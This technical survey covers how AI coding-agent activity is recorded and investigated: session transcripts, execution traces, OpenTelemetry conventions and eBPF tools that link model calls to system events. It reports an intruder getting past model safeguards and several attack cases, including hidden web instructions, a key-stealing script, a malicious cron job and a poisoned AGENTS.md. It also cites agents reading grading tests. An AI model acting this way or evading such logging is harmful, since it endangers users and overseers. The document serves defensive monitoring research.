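Coding agents usually save a transcript of each session on the user's computer, even if nobody has set up other logging. Many use JSONL, a text format with one record per line. Claude Code stores its transcripts under `~/.claude/projects/`. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (2026) gives an example of Codex's transcripts, which are sorted by date under `~/.codex/sessions/`. IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, the documentation for a forensic tool, lists the locations for Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and several others.

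Files that record an agent's conversation look much like API call logs, but they don't record the requests. Gruber and Hilgert examined what such files leave out in OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. They then compared successive copies to find which files each action had changed.

The session files were the richest source. They link each tool call to its result through a shared identifier and record errors, stop reasons and token counts. However, OpenClaw doesn't save the context it assembles for a model call. Some session data lists the memory and instruction files that OpenClaw inserted, along with their lengths, but this list is sometimes missing and may describe only the latest state. An investigator can recover older versions of a file from the agent's read and write calls, unless a person edited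 the file directly.

For the invoice run, a session file could mislead a reader about the cause. If the harness saved the tool's result before truncating it, the file would contain all 73 invoices, and the reader could assume the model had seen them all. Token counts could reveal the mistake, because an increase of about 3,300 tokens is too small for 73 invoices. Codex writes these counts into its session files, according to *Codex CLI Session Forensics* (2026).

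OpenClaw also writes runtime logs, which record when each tool call started and ended and sometimes which tools the model could use. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes any of these logs that are more than 24 hours old, so an investigator should copy them before restarting the agent. Deleted session files tend to be easier to recover because OpenClaw only renames them.

A missing file proves little. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a text file. They tested only one operating system and examined only the disk. OpenClaw was also changing quickly at the time, so the exact file locations may soon be out of date.

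Session files are also easy to change. *Lab Notes* (2026) points out that Claude Code's files have no protection beyond ordinary file permissions, so an intruder who controls the user's account can edit or delete them. Sending copies to a protected machine while the agent works reduces this risk. With OpenClaw, an investigator can also compare the session files with the runtime logs. A tool call that appears only in the runtime logs may be a sign of tampering.

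If the model runs on the same computer as the agent, no outside provider has a second copy of the calls. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) catalogues the files that Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs for running local models, leave behind.

### The OpenAnalysis case

In 2026, security researchers at OpenAnalysis (OALABS) recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions that an intruder had left on someone else's server. The server's owner had noticed the break-in, downloaded the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine, and shared it with the researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the investigation.

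The directory contained complete installations of Claude Code and Codex. Their session files held the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning text and any refusals. The researchers had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to help them sort the files. The sessions and other files in the directory documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The intruder got past the models' safeguards in most cases.

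The files also contained the work of a software developer, the original owner of the Claude Code installation. The researchers discovered this by putting the sessions in chronological order. Timestamps showed that the installation had been in use for months before an attacker broke into the developer's machine on 2 February 2026, and the oldest sessions concerned website design and other harmless projects. The attacker copied everything to another server two weeks after the break-in. An investigator who assumed that the installation had only one user could have blamed the developer for the attacks.

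The sessions covered only what passed through the agents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the intruder had asked for ways to make money from the stolen data, but the logs contained no confirmation that any had succeeded. The intruder had also given Claude a résumé to edit, which the researchers used with other evidence to infer who the intruder was.

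Cisco Talos, a security research group, has collected many more prompt logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The collection probably over-represents careless attackers, since it would not include those who deleted or protected their session files.

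## Execution traces

An API call log lists model calls, but an investigator has to work out which run each call belongs to and what happened between calls. An execution trace already contains this information because the harness, or a library inside it, records it while the agent works.

### Spans and the tree they form

Besides a name, a start time and an end time, each span in a trace has five fields:

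- **Trace identifier:** a long random number that all spans of one run share.
- **Span identifier:** a shorter number for this one step.
- **Parent link:** the identifier of the span within which this step ran. The first span of a run has no parent and forms the root of the tree.
- **Attributes:** named values that describe the step, such as the model's name or the number of tokens.
- **Status:** whether the step ended in an error.

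A trace viewer uses the parent links to arrange the spans as a tree. For the invoice run, the tree could look like this:

```
invoke_agent invoice-assistant      0.0–4.0 s
├── chat (first model call)         0.1–1.2 s   output: tool call
├── execute_tool find_invoices      1.2–1.8 s   result: 73 invoices
│   └── GET /invoices               1.3–1.7 s   status code 200
└── chat (second model call)        1.9–3.9 s   input: 50 invoices
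```

The tool span contains 73 invoices and the second model call contains 50. Only the harness's own code ran in the tenth of a second between them, so the harness must have lost the other 23. If its developers had given the context-building step its own span, the trace would also show which part of the harness to examine.

This works only if the tool span records the result before the harness shortens it. If the harness shortens the result inside the function that the span covers, the tool span also contains 50 invoices and the tool appears to be at fault. The response size in the inner span, if the harness recorded it, would reveal the mistake.

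None of these spans has an error status, since every step finished normally. Even a real error can be hard to find among hundreds of spans. Honeycomb, whose monitoring product displays traces, advises developers to pass a failed tool call's error status up to the parent span. But an error on the parent doesn't prove that the run failed, because the agent may have retried successfully.

### How programs produce spans

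Instrumentation is the code that creates spans, and much of it consists of wrappers. A wrapper replaces an existing function, starts a span, calls the original function and ends the span when that function returns. In Python, a developer can add a wrapper with a decorator, a short marker written above the function. Some libraries install wrappers when the program starts. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database company, shows that one line of code is enough to trace calls through OpenAI's Python library.

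Many harnesses use a framework, a library of ready-made parts for building agents. The developer can supply a function, known as a callback, that the framework calls whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a model call. The developer gets spans only for events for which the framework supports callbacks.

AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describe a Python package that puts a wrapper around each public method of an agent, meaning each function that other code is supposed to call. The wrapper works as follows:

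1. It records a start event with the method's name and a summary of the arguments.
2. It calls the original method.
3. If the output contains a marked section of reasoning text, it removes that section and records it separately.
4. If the method succeeds, it records the duration and a summary of the result, and returns the result.
5. If the method fails, it records the error and passes it on.

AgentTrace sorts its records into three kinds. Operational records cover the agent's methods, including their timing and outcome. Cognitive records cover the exchange with the model, including any plan or reasoning text in the output. Contextual records cover access to outside systems such as databases, web services and files. All three share trace identifiers, so an investigator can see which database query ran during which method.

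If the invoice tool queried an SQL database, the contextual record would include the row count, 73. The number of invoices the model received might be harder to establish. AlSayyad and colleagues list raw prompts among the cognitive data but describe the stored records as excerpts. If the harness shortened the list in a private method, that step would have no record of its own.

AgentTrace writes operational and cognitive records to a local file, but by default it sends contextual records, which include database queries, only to a separate trace store. An investigator who copied just the local file would miss those queries. The third step of the wrapper also changes what the harness receives, which could matter if the harness normally sends reasoning text back to the model. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements, and they did not test whether the records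 help people find faults.

### Passing identifiers between programs

Within one program, the tracing library keeps track of the current span and makes it the parent of each new span. If the harness runs a tool in a background thread, it has to pass the current span to that thread, or the tool's span will have no parent.

Between programs, the identifiers have to travel with the request. The web standard for this, W3C Trace Context, defines a header that contains the trace identifier and the sender's span identifier. When a harness calls a tool server, three things should happen:

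1. The harness starts a span for the tool call and adds its identifiers to the request.
2. The server reads them and starts its own span, with the same trace identifier and the harness's span as its parent.
3. Both programs send their finished spans to the same trace store, which joins them.

The same method works when one agent calls another over a network. If an agent leaves a task for another agent in a file or queue, the task has to include the identifiers.

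The local pipes that many Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools use have no HTTP headers, so the harness has to put the identifiers in the message itself. According to Greptime, agents and MCP servers used to produce separate traces, and OpenTelemetry introduced conventions for MCP in version 1.39 to join them. Both sides have to support the method. If the server ignores the identifiers, it starts a trace of its own:

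```
Trace A
invoke_agent invoice-assistant
├── chat (first model call)
├── tools/call find_invoices (client side)
└── chat (second model call)

Trace B
tools/call find_invoices (server side)
└── database query                  73 rows
```

Trace A looks complete. The client-side span has a start, an end and no error, and nothing in the tree shows that a second trace exists. An investigator who knows about the server can search for trace B by time and tool name, but this becomes unreliable if many agents call the same tool at once. Matching the traces is much more reliable if both sides recorded a session identifier and a request number, which are among the attributes in OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions.

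A harness crash can also break the tree. Tracing libraries usually send a span only after its step has ended, so the spans for finished steps may arrive without the root span, and the viewer then shows disconnected branches. These are easier to deal with than two separate traces because they still share a trace identifier.

A wrong link between spans may do more harm than a missing one, because nothing looks broken. If a harness handles several requests at once and mixes up their current spans, a tool call from one run appears in another run's tree. Checking that the tool call's identifier also appears in the model's output should expose this kind of error.

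### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Tracing tools can combine spans from different programs only if the programs use the same names for things. OpenTelemetry set up a group in April 2024 to agree on names for generative AI. The group began with model calls and has since added agents, tools and MCP.

| Span name begins with | Step |
|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | An agent's work on a task |
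| `invoke_workflow` | A sequence of steps that a developer fixed in advance |
| `chat` | A model call |
| `execute_tool` | A tool call |
| `tools/call` | A tool call through MCP |
| `retrieval` | A search in a document collection or similar source |
| `create_agent` | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* assigns the kind `INTERNAL` to spans for agents that run inside the caller's program and `CLIENT` to spans for agents on a remote service. A `CLIENT` span with no children may represent a long run with many model calls, because the remote service might not share its own spans with the caller.

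The conventions are still unfinished. In May 2026, Greptime described their status as "Development" and found no public date for a stable version. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions now have their own repository. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model calls, reports that the move came with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions and that the new repository still has the "Development" label.

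Changes between versions can mislead an investigator. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and separate events for each message with three attributes for the instructions, the input and the output. Libraries that followed version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old format until the operator chooses the new one. If two libraries in one harness follow different versions, a search for only the newer name misses some model calls.

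A trace can also contain duplicates, because general instrumentation and MCP instrumentation can both record the same tool call. Under the conventions, the MCP instrumentation should add its attributes to the existing span, but if it doesn't detect that span, the call appears twice.

TrueFoundry points out that two teams can both follow OpenTelemetry's format and still disagree about what counts as a model call. For example, one library might record a call with two retries as one span, while another might record it as three. An investigator would need to know how each library counts retries before comparing two agents by their number of model calls.

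### Message content and privacy

By default, the spans don't contain messages or the arguments and results of tool calls. OpenTelemetry makes recording them optional because of storage costs, regulation, the risk to personal data, and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to user data. In many companies, every engineer who keeps a system running can open its traces, but most of them have no reason to read customers' invoices.

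The default would make the invoice run much harder to diagnose. The tree would keep its shape but lose the figures 73 and 50. An engineer could still estimate from the token counts that the model received about 50 invoices, but couldn't tell from the trace how many the tool had returned.

Developers can partly avoid this problem without recording any messages. The harness could add the number of rows and bytes in each tool result as attributes, both before and after processing it. These numbers usually reveal little about customers, and they would be enough to find the cut in the invoice run. They would not help with an error in the wording of a message, such as an instruction the model could misread.

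OpenTelemetry describes two ways of recording the full content. The simpler one stores the messages as span attributes, which suits test systems and other places where the volume is small and privacy rules permit it. But trace stores often limit attribute size, and instrumentation may have a setting that shortens long messages. An investigator who finds only 50 invoices in a span therefore has to check whether the harness shortened the list sent to the model or the instrumentation shortened the record. A token count too high for 50 invoices would suggest that the instrumentation shortened the record.

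For production systems with sensitive data or high volume, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the messages separately and putting only a reference on the span. The operator can then restrict access to the messages and delete them on a different schedule. Routine deletion can remove messages that the trace still refers to, so an investigator should save them early. Before the conventions moved to their new repository, they had no common format for these references and listed defining one as remaining work.

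Operators can also redact messages before the instrumentation records them, using a hook, a function that OpenTelemetry allows them to supply. The model still receives the original text, so a redacted record differs from the model's context. If the hook replaces every customer's name with the same placeholder, the record cannot show that an agent confused two customers. A different placeholder for each customer, used consistently, would preserve that evidence while hiding the names.

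Sampling can remove whole runs from the record. Many operators keep only a fraction of their traces to save money, and some tracing systems select which ones to keep when the run starts. The model and provider may be known by then, but not whether the run will fail. An operator who selects traces after the run ends can keep every run with an error, although the invoice run would not have counted as one. OpenTelemetry recommends calling the hook whether or not the trace is kept, so a run's messages can be saved even if its spans aren't.

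### PROV-AGENT and the path of the data

A span tree shows which step ran inside which other step, but not which data a step used. In the invoice run, the tool call and the second model call are both children of the agent's span. A reader can tell that the model call used the tool call's result only by knowing how a harness works or by comparing the contents of the two calls.

Provenance systems record this kind of dependence directly. The W3C's provenance standard, PROV, represents a history as a graph with three kinds of node. Entities are pieces of data or other things, activities use and produce entities, and agents are responsible for activities. A PROV agent can be a person, an organisation or a program.

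Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues extended this standard to AI agents in *PROV-AGENT* (2025). They treat model calls and tool calls as activities, and prompts and responses as entities. They designed it for scientific workflows, in which a model's output may feed into a simulation or an experiment that involves no AI. A researcher can trace a suspicious result back through the graph to the model call that contributed to it and the data that call used.

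For the invoice run, a complete graph would contain this path:

```
tool call → list of 73 invoices → cut by the harness
          → list of 50 invoices → second model call → "50,000 euros"
```

An investigator could trace the wrong total back to the cut in three steps, from the answer to the model call, then to the short list, then to the activity that produced the list. The graph contains that activity only if someone instrumented it. Otherwise, the list of 50 has no recorded origin or appears to come straight from the tool. An entity with no recorded origin is still a useful clue, because it shows where a step is missing from the graph.

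Such a graph shows that the second model call received the short list, but not how much any one invoice influenced the answer. A model call may receive dozens of documents and use only one, yet the graph links all of them to the answer in the same way.

### Reasoning, permissions and links between agents

Few logging systems record why an agent acted or what it had permission to do. In their November 2026 review of 90 studies, Wang and colleagues compare 16 approaches to logging. In the discussion, they name two that record reasoning (AgentTrace and a system by Vispute and colleagues) and three that record permissions.

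Wang and colleagues attribute this scarcity to how the information is produced. A wrapper can copy a tool's arguments and measure its duration without the agent's help. Reasoning can be recorded only if it appears in the model's output, and permissions are often stored in another system, so someone has to link them to the action. If the original log lacks this information, later analysis can only infer it. An investigator should therefore treat a plan that a program reconstructed after the run as an interpretation, even if the trace viewer shows it beside recorded steps.

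Permission records matter most when an agent does something it should not have been able to do. A span can show that the agent deleted a file, but without a record of its permissions at the time, nobody can tell whether the agent bypassed a restriction or the operator never set one. Of the three approaches, one links each action to the authority that a user or another agent delegated. Another stores access details together with the sending and receiving agents. The third records the agent's identity and the path it took, so that a program can check each action against a policy.

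Some commercial gateways also record part of this information. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* describes a product that creates a span for every model call or MCP tool call that passes through it. The span for a tool call includes the identity used for the call and a status such as "completed", "error" or "denied by policy". The "denied by policy" status is helpful because a refused action leaves no trace in the system the agent tried to reach. This is the vendor's own description of a product in public preview.

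The review also found that logging systems capture steps inside one agent more consistently than exchanges between agents. Even if two agents each have a detailed log of the same exchange, an investigator has to guess how the entries are connected unless one of the logs records it. Wang and colleagues list several ways to preserve this connection, including shared trace identifiers and records of who delegated a task to whom.

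### Steps that the framework does not report

A trace records only the steps that someone has instrumented. If a framework silently truncates tool results in a function that no one has wrapped, the trace contains no span for the truncation. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that a step did not happen. In the invoice run, the spans before and after the truncation reveal it, but only because they include the contents or the number of invoices.

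Gaps of this kind are common partly because instrumentation takes a lot of work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that developers have to find suitable places in each framework to attach it, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and update it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. A new version of a framework may add a step that the instrumentation does not cover until it is updated.

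Execution traces also miss the actions of programs that the agent starts, unless those programs have their own instrumentation. A script usually appears as a single tool span. A gateway such as Snowflake's can record model calls from an uninstrumented script, but only if the script sends them through the gateway.

Some tracing tools need no changes to the application's source code. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of such a tool. It uses eBPF and language-specific instrumentation to trace running Linux programs, and can record requests between services even if the framework never reported those requests. It would probably still miss the cut in the invoice run, because the harness shortened the list in its own memory without sending a request to another program.

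## Operating-system events and joining them to model calls

When an agent runs a script, an execution trace usually contains one span for it, with a name such as "run script", a duration and an exit code. But the script can start other programs, read any file its user may read and contact other machines. Programs do all of this through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, so a tool that records system calls can list these actions even if nobody has instrumented the script or the harness.

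### What the events add to a tool span

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a tampered script while checking a bibliography. The transcript contains one tool call with exit code 0, the usual sign of success. The system calls show that the script started a file-transfer program, which opened the user's private key and then connected to an outside server.

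Three kinds of event are the most useful to an investigator:

- **Process events** occur when a program starts or ends. They give its name, its arguments and the process that started it.
- **File events** occur when a process opens, writes, renames or deletes a file. They give the file's path.
- **Connection events** occur when a process contacts another machine. They give the address and port.

These events can also show that a step did less or more than it appears to. In an ordinary run of the bibliography task, the agent started a script for searching Google Scholar. The script failed because a library was missing, and the system calls confirm that it never contacted a server. In the same run, a few lines of code that look like one action in the transcript connected 35 times to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

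Bühler and colleagues looked for such differences in 88 task-model combinations where all three runs passed the task's tests. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. In six, the agent read the test files used for grading.

A list of events is much less useful for judging whether an action was appropriate. The same researchers wrote fixed rules that raise an alert when, for example, a process reads a private key or contacts an unlisted server. The agent carried out a planted malicious instruction in 18 runs. The rules caught 14 of them and raised no false alarms in the 32 other runs. All four misses involved the same harmful change to a project's settings. The rules allow changes inside the agent's working folder because ordinary coding tasks require them. To judge such a change, an investigator needs to find the model call behind it and see what the user and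 the model had asked for.

### Reading text at the TLS library

eBPF lets an administrator attach a small program, called a probe, to a chosen point in the kernel or in another program. When a process reaches that point, the kernel runs the probe and then lets the process continue. Before loading a probe, the kernel checks that the probe will finish and access memory safely.

Probes on the system calls for sending and receiving data get only encrypted text from most model calls, because the TLS library encrypts the text before the kernel receives it. Azizi (2021), in *Debugging with eBPF Part 3*, therefore attaches probes to the library's own functions. In OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, a program calls `SSL_write` to send data and `SSL_read` to receive it. Recording both takes four probes:

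1. When the harness calls `SSL_write`, a probe notes where the unencrypted text is in memory.
2. When `SSL_write` returns, a probe checks how many bytes the library accepted and copies them.
3. When the harness calls `SSL_read`, a probe notes where the library will put the decrypted text. There is nothing to copy yet.
4. When `SSL_read` returns, a probe copies the text that has arrived.

The probes store each memory location under the ID of the thread that made the call. This keeps the messages separate when several threads communicate at once.

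The method doesn't need exported keys or a proxy, and it identifies the process that sent each message, which a packet capture can't do. However, it needs administrator rights. According to Debian's manual page, only the root user can run *sslsniff(8)*, a tool that reads text from three TLS libraries in this way. The eBPF tool from OpenTelemetry mentioned earlier requires root or specific privileges and, on most systems, Linux 5.8 or later. It recognises calls to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other providers, as well as MCP calls.

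Some programs contain their own copy of the TLS library, so probes on the system's shared copy record nothing from them. These include Claude Code and programs that run on Node.js, according to the documentation for AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues' tool. AgentSight instead looks for the TLS functions inside the program's own file.

Recorders can also lose events. Probes put their data in a buffer of limited size, and if the program that empties it is too slow, the kernel drops some events. Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) explains that the kernel also limits how many probes can wait for kernel functions to return, by default to 4,096 in the version examined, and misses events beyond that limit. An empty record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, unless the recorder also counts the events it loses.

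For the invoice run, the four probes would show 73 invoices coming in and 50 going out, the same evidence that decrypted traffic would give. eBPF has a bigger advantage if the invoice tool returns its list through a local pipe, which a packet capture misses. The kernel handles the pipe, so a probe on the harness's read calls could record all 14,600 bytes.

Cutting the list involves no system call, so it produces no event. As with spans, a list may look shortened only because of a limit in the recorder. Azizi's example program copies at most a fixed number of bytes per call.

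### How AgentSight joins events to model calls

The text from the TLS library and the events from the kernel are separate streams, and file events contain no reference to model calls. AgentSight joins the streams in six steps.

1. **Filtering.** Probes in the kernel follow every process that the agent starts, directly or through other processes. They discard events from the rest of the machine.
2. **Completing the records.** A program outside the kernel reassembles streamed responses and replaces the kernel's internal file numbers with full paths.
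3. **Process ancestry.** The program builds a tree of processes from the events in which one process starts another. If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a compiler, the compiler's actions belong to the agent.
4. **Time.** The program links an event to a model response that arrived shortly before it. The window is 100 to 500 milliseconds.
5. **Arguments.** The program compares file names, web addresses and commands in the model's response with the arguments of the system calls that follow.
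6. **Interpretation.** A second language model receives the joined record with instructions to act as a security analyst. It writes an assessment and gives a confidence score.

Process ancestry can establish that an action came from the agent, but not which model call led to it, and a run may include hundreds of calls. The time window narrows the choice, and works best for actions that start immediately, such as opening a file. A compiler may open files for several minutes, so most of its events fall outside any window and have to be linked to a model call through the process that started the compiler.

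Matching arguments is the most specific of the three signals, because a long file name rarely appears in two responses by chance. It fails when a script chooses its own files, since their names never appear in the model's response. It can also fail if a program changes the command before it is executed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, compared what models requested with what the receiving programs got. On Windows, Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text.

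The problem is probably much smaller on Linux, where AgentSight runs. Yang and colleagues checked about 167,000 Linux calls in which the harness passed the command to the shell as an argument, and every command arrived unchanged. Harnesses that type commands into an interactive shell are less reliable. Of 245 batches of keystrokes containing a tab or a certain use of the exclamation mark, 186 changed.

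A simple text comparison can also find differences that don't matter, because two differently written commands may do the same thing. It wrongly marked 15 of 35 equivalent pairs as different. Yang and colleagues avoided these errors by comparing the commands with the shell's own parser.

Zheng and colleagues argue that the three signals together establish causes definitively. That seems too strong, because they don't explain how AgentSight handles disagreements between the signals or report how many of its links are correct.

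### Three case studies

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight in three situations. In the first, they asked a software agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page, where a hidden instruction led it to read the file listing the computer's user accounts and send that file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering everything from the page visit to the file transfer. The second model gave the record a high attack score because the agent's actions didn't fit its task.

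The merging makes the record much easier to read, but the smaller total doesn't measure accuracy, because linking an event to the wrong model call would also reduce the total.

In the second case, a research agent called a web search tool with incorrect arguments, received an error and repeated the same call. AgentSight detected unusual resource use in the API calls, and the second model identified the repeated tool error as the cause. The diagnosis needed hardly any kernel events, and a good API call log would probably have been enough.

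In the third case, six Claude Code agents worked on the same software project, and AgentSight produced 3,153 events after merging. These events showed that some agents had to wait for others and often retried because another process had locked a file they needed. Kernel events are useful here because each agent's own transcript might show only a slow or failed command. Zheng and colleagues suggest that separating the agents' roles more clearly could save time and tokens, but they didn't test this.

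The three cases demonstrate what the method can find. They don't provide an error rate, which would require a set of runs with known correct links. Researchers could then calculate two figures:

precision = correct links made / all links made

recall = correct links made / all links that should exist

Low precision means that the tool often blames the wrong model call, and low recall means that it often finds no call at all.

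### Two model calls in one time window

Suppose one harness process handles questions from two users at the same time. One wants the total of the March invoices, and the other wants the total for April. The invoices are in local files, and the harness starts a small program to add them up.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Response A arrives and requests a total for `march.csv` |
| 150 ms | Response B arrives and requests a total for `april.csv` |
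| 300 ms | A program started by the harness opens `march.csv` |

The result depends on the length of the window. A 100-millisecond window contains neither response, so the event gets no link. A 200-millisecond window contains only response B, so the event is linked to the wrong response. A 500-millisecond window contains both, but choosing the more recent one would again give B.

Process ancestry can't be used to tell which response led to the program starting, because the same harness process received both responses and started the program. It could be if each user had a separate harness process. Here, only the program's arguments identify the response, because they include the name `march.csv`, which appears in response A and not in response B.

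If both responses had requested `total_invoices.py`, and the script itself selected the file, an investigator could not answer the question from the three signals. The harness could prevent this by passing the tool call's identifier to the script as an argument. The process event would then contain the identifier, and an investigator could match it to the one in the model's response. But this requires changing the harness, which AgentSight's designers wanted to avoid.

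### A job that runs after the agent has exited

Some agents create scheduled jobs as part of their normal work, for instance when a user asks for a reminder. On Linux, a background service called cron often runs these jobs. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a malicious cron job to explain where AgentSight's method stops working. In the example, an agent writes a script, adds an hourly entry to cron's schedule and exits. An hour later, cron starts the script, which connects to an attacker's machine.

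Tracing the process's ancestry leads to cron, because cron, not the agent, started the script. The hour between the model's response and the connection is also thousands of times longer than the time window. Matching the script's name might still reveal the link, but AgentSight's filter has already discarded the event because it came from a process outside the agent's tree.

Recording every process on the machine would preserve the later action but wouldn't identify its cause. Only the schedule and the script connect the model call to that action, so an investigator has to find out what wrote those two files. If the recorder ran during the agent's session, its file events show this, and the investigator could trace them back by hand or use AgentLoupe, which does so automatically.

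### Labels that travel with processes, files and sockets

AgentLoupe also reads model calls at the TLS library. When it recognises a new, independent prompt, the kernel gives the thread that sent it a number, called a chain identifier. This number then spreads according to fixed rules:

- A new process receives the number of the process that started it.
- When a process with a number writes a file, the file receives the number. AgentLoupe attaches it to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, so renaming the file doesn't remove it.
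- A process that later opens or runs the file receives the file's number.
- When a process with a number connects or sends data, its socket receives the number. A socket is one end of a connection, and a process that receives data through a socket with a number takes it over.

Every recorded event includes a number that lets AgentLoupe group events with model calls without using a time window. In the cron example, the agent's process passes its number to the script and the schedule. An hour later, the processes that open and run these files receive the same number, and so does the connection they make.

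Bao and colleagues ran this attack with Claude Code and recorded 165 log entries from five exchanges with the model. The entries connected the user's request to the script, the scheduled run and the network connection. All five exchanges belonged to one session chain, so an investigator might still have to read them to find the one that produced the script.

In the second case, the agent wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read when they start. In a later session, a user made an ordinary request and the agent ran the command from that file. AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries from five exchanges, and the number on `AGENTS.md` connected the two sessions.

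A language model then assessed both cases and rated its own confidence at 0.95 and 0.90. These ratings don't measure how accurate the links are. Bao and colleagues state that nobody has yet quantified the rates of false and missed links, and they list a direct comparison with other tools on such cases as future work. Their claim that AgentSight would miss both attacks therefore rests on reasoning about its design, though that reasoning is convincing.

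The labels don't necessarily separate the two invoice questions. If the harness sends each model call from a separate thread, each thread has its own number and the two runs stay separate. If one thread sends both prompts before the program opens `march.csv`, the number for the April question would probably replace the one for March, and the program would inherit the wrong number.

AgentLoupe also captures at most about 128 KiB of text from each TLS record. It marks incomplete messages, so an investigator can tell whether the recorder or the harness cut the text.

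### False and missed links

Labels can spread too far, a problem that security researchers knew long before AI agents and call dependency explosion. *HADES* (2024), which describes a system for detecting attacks on company networks, explains that it arises in long-running processes when an analyst cautiously treats every input as a cause of every later output. A harness that runs all day can have the same problem.

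Suppose an agent reads one invoice file for each of 40 customers in the morning and writes one report per customer in the afternoon. A rule that links every report to every file produces 1,600 links, of which only 40 are correct. Its precision is 2.5%, even though it misses no correct link.

AgentLoupe reduces this problem by starting a new chain for each independent prompt. It records the link to the old chain separately, so an investigator can still follow it. Two other rules stop an older number from replacing a newer one and stop numbers from spreading between sessions. AgentLoupe also records each transfer it blocks, so two sessions could still be connected through the poisoned `AGENTS.md`.

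These rules can't show which data a process used within one chain. If someone requests all 40 reports in a single prompt, every file and report belongs to the same chain. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey of older systems, concludes that only more detailed data collection can fundamentally solve dependency explosion. For agents, that could mean recording which tool call opened each file.

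*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool that labels processes and files but doesn't read model calls. In the test, a script wrote a file and renamed it, and then an unrelated program read the file. The researchers ran the test 30 times for each of two versions of the tool on each of two computers, and the tool reconstructed the expected chain every time. An execution trace of the same workload didn't extend beyond the agent's own software. The results were repeatable on one known chain, but the test didn't measure how many false links would appear on a busy machine.

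Under one of Agent-Warden's rules, a process passes its label to its parent when it ends, even if the parent never used its output. The rule creates some false links by design, but it keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the agent. If the parent has already ended, Linux assigns the process a new parent, often a general system service, which may then receive the label.

Agent-Warden misses file access through `io_uring`, a newer Linux interface for reading and writing data, and access to files that a program maps directly into its memory. Cui and colleagues also warn that file labels last only as long as the kernel keeps the inode in memory, so a restart removes them and a memory shortage can too. A scheduled job that first runs after a restart would have no link to the agent that created it, unless the operator had saved the earlier file events elsewhere.

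## Recording an agent without changing what it does

AgentSight and AgentLoupe use processor time on the machine they record. A proxy handles every model call, and a wrapper runs each time the harness calls a tool. All of these recording methods can change the run that an investigator wants to understand, which programmers call the probe effect. In ordinary software, it mostly affects timing. A program with several parts running in parallel may freeze in normal use but work with a debugger attached, because the debugger changes which part finishes first.

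A recorder can change what an agent does by delaying it or by altering the text in the model's context. The model chooses its next action from that context, so altering it can change the action even when there is no noticeable delay.

### How recording can change a run

Delay matters most when a step is close to a time limit. Suppose the harness waits 10 seconds for a tool, and the invoice service usually takes 9.8. A recorder that slows the lookup by 3% pushes it to about 10.1 seconds, and the model receives a timeout error instead of a list of invoices. It may then repeat the call or look for the information elsewhere. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that unexpected tool failures often lead OpenAI's models to misbehave, so a timeout caused by the recorder can also lead to misbehavior.

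Limits on the length of a run can have a similar effect. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave coding agents at most 30 model turns and 15 minutes per task. Of 570 runs under ordinary instructions, 117 reached the turn limit. In such a run, spending one turn on a retry could keep the agent from finishing.

A proxy that waits for a complete response before passing it on also prevents streaming, and the client may time out before any text arrives. If the proxy drops a header it doesn't recognise, it may disable a feature the harness requested. Some gateways store responses and return the stored copy when a request is repeated, so a retry can't produce a different answer. A proxy that inserts an identifier near the start of each context can stop the provider's cache from matching, which makes every call slower and more expensive.

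A wrapper can change a tool's result before the harness receives it. Suppose a developer adds a wrapper to investigate the invoice run, and it converts the list into indented text for the log but mistakenly returns the indented version to the harness too. Each invoice now takes up 250 bytes instead of 200, so only 40 invoices fit within the 10,000-byte limit. The agent answers 40,000 euros, and the log records a different error from the one the developer was investigating.

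A logging wrapper can also change how an agent handles errors. If the wrapper catches a tool's error, logs it and returns the message as ordinary text, the harness treats the call as a success and doesn't retry.

An agent may also read its own logs. If they are in its working folder, a search for "March" could return the log of an earlier run and the wrong total with it. This may be rare on short tasks. In 40 of Ghosh's runs, the agent could read and edit its own transcript, but none of its tool calls named the folder that held it. An agent that searches a whole project would be more likely to find such a file. Keeping logs out of the agent's reach also protects the evidence. In a few other runs, only Ghosh's separate log showed a change that the agent had made and then undone.

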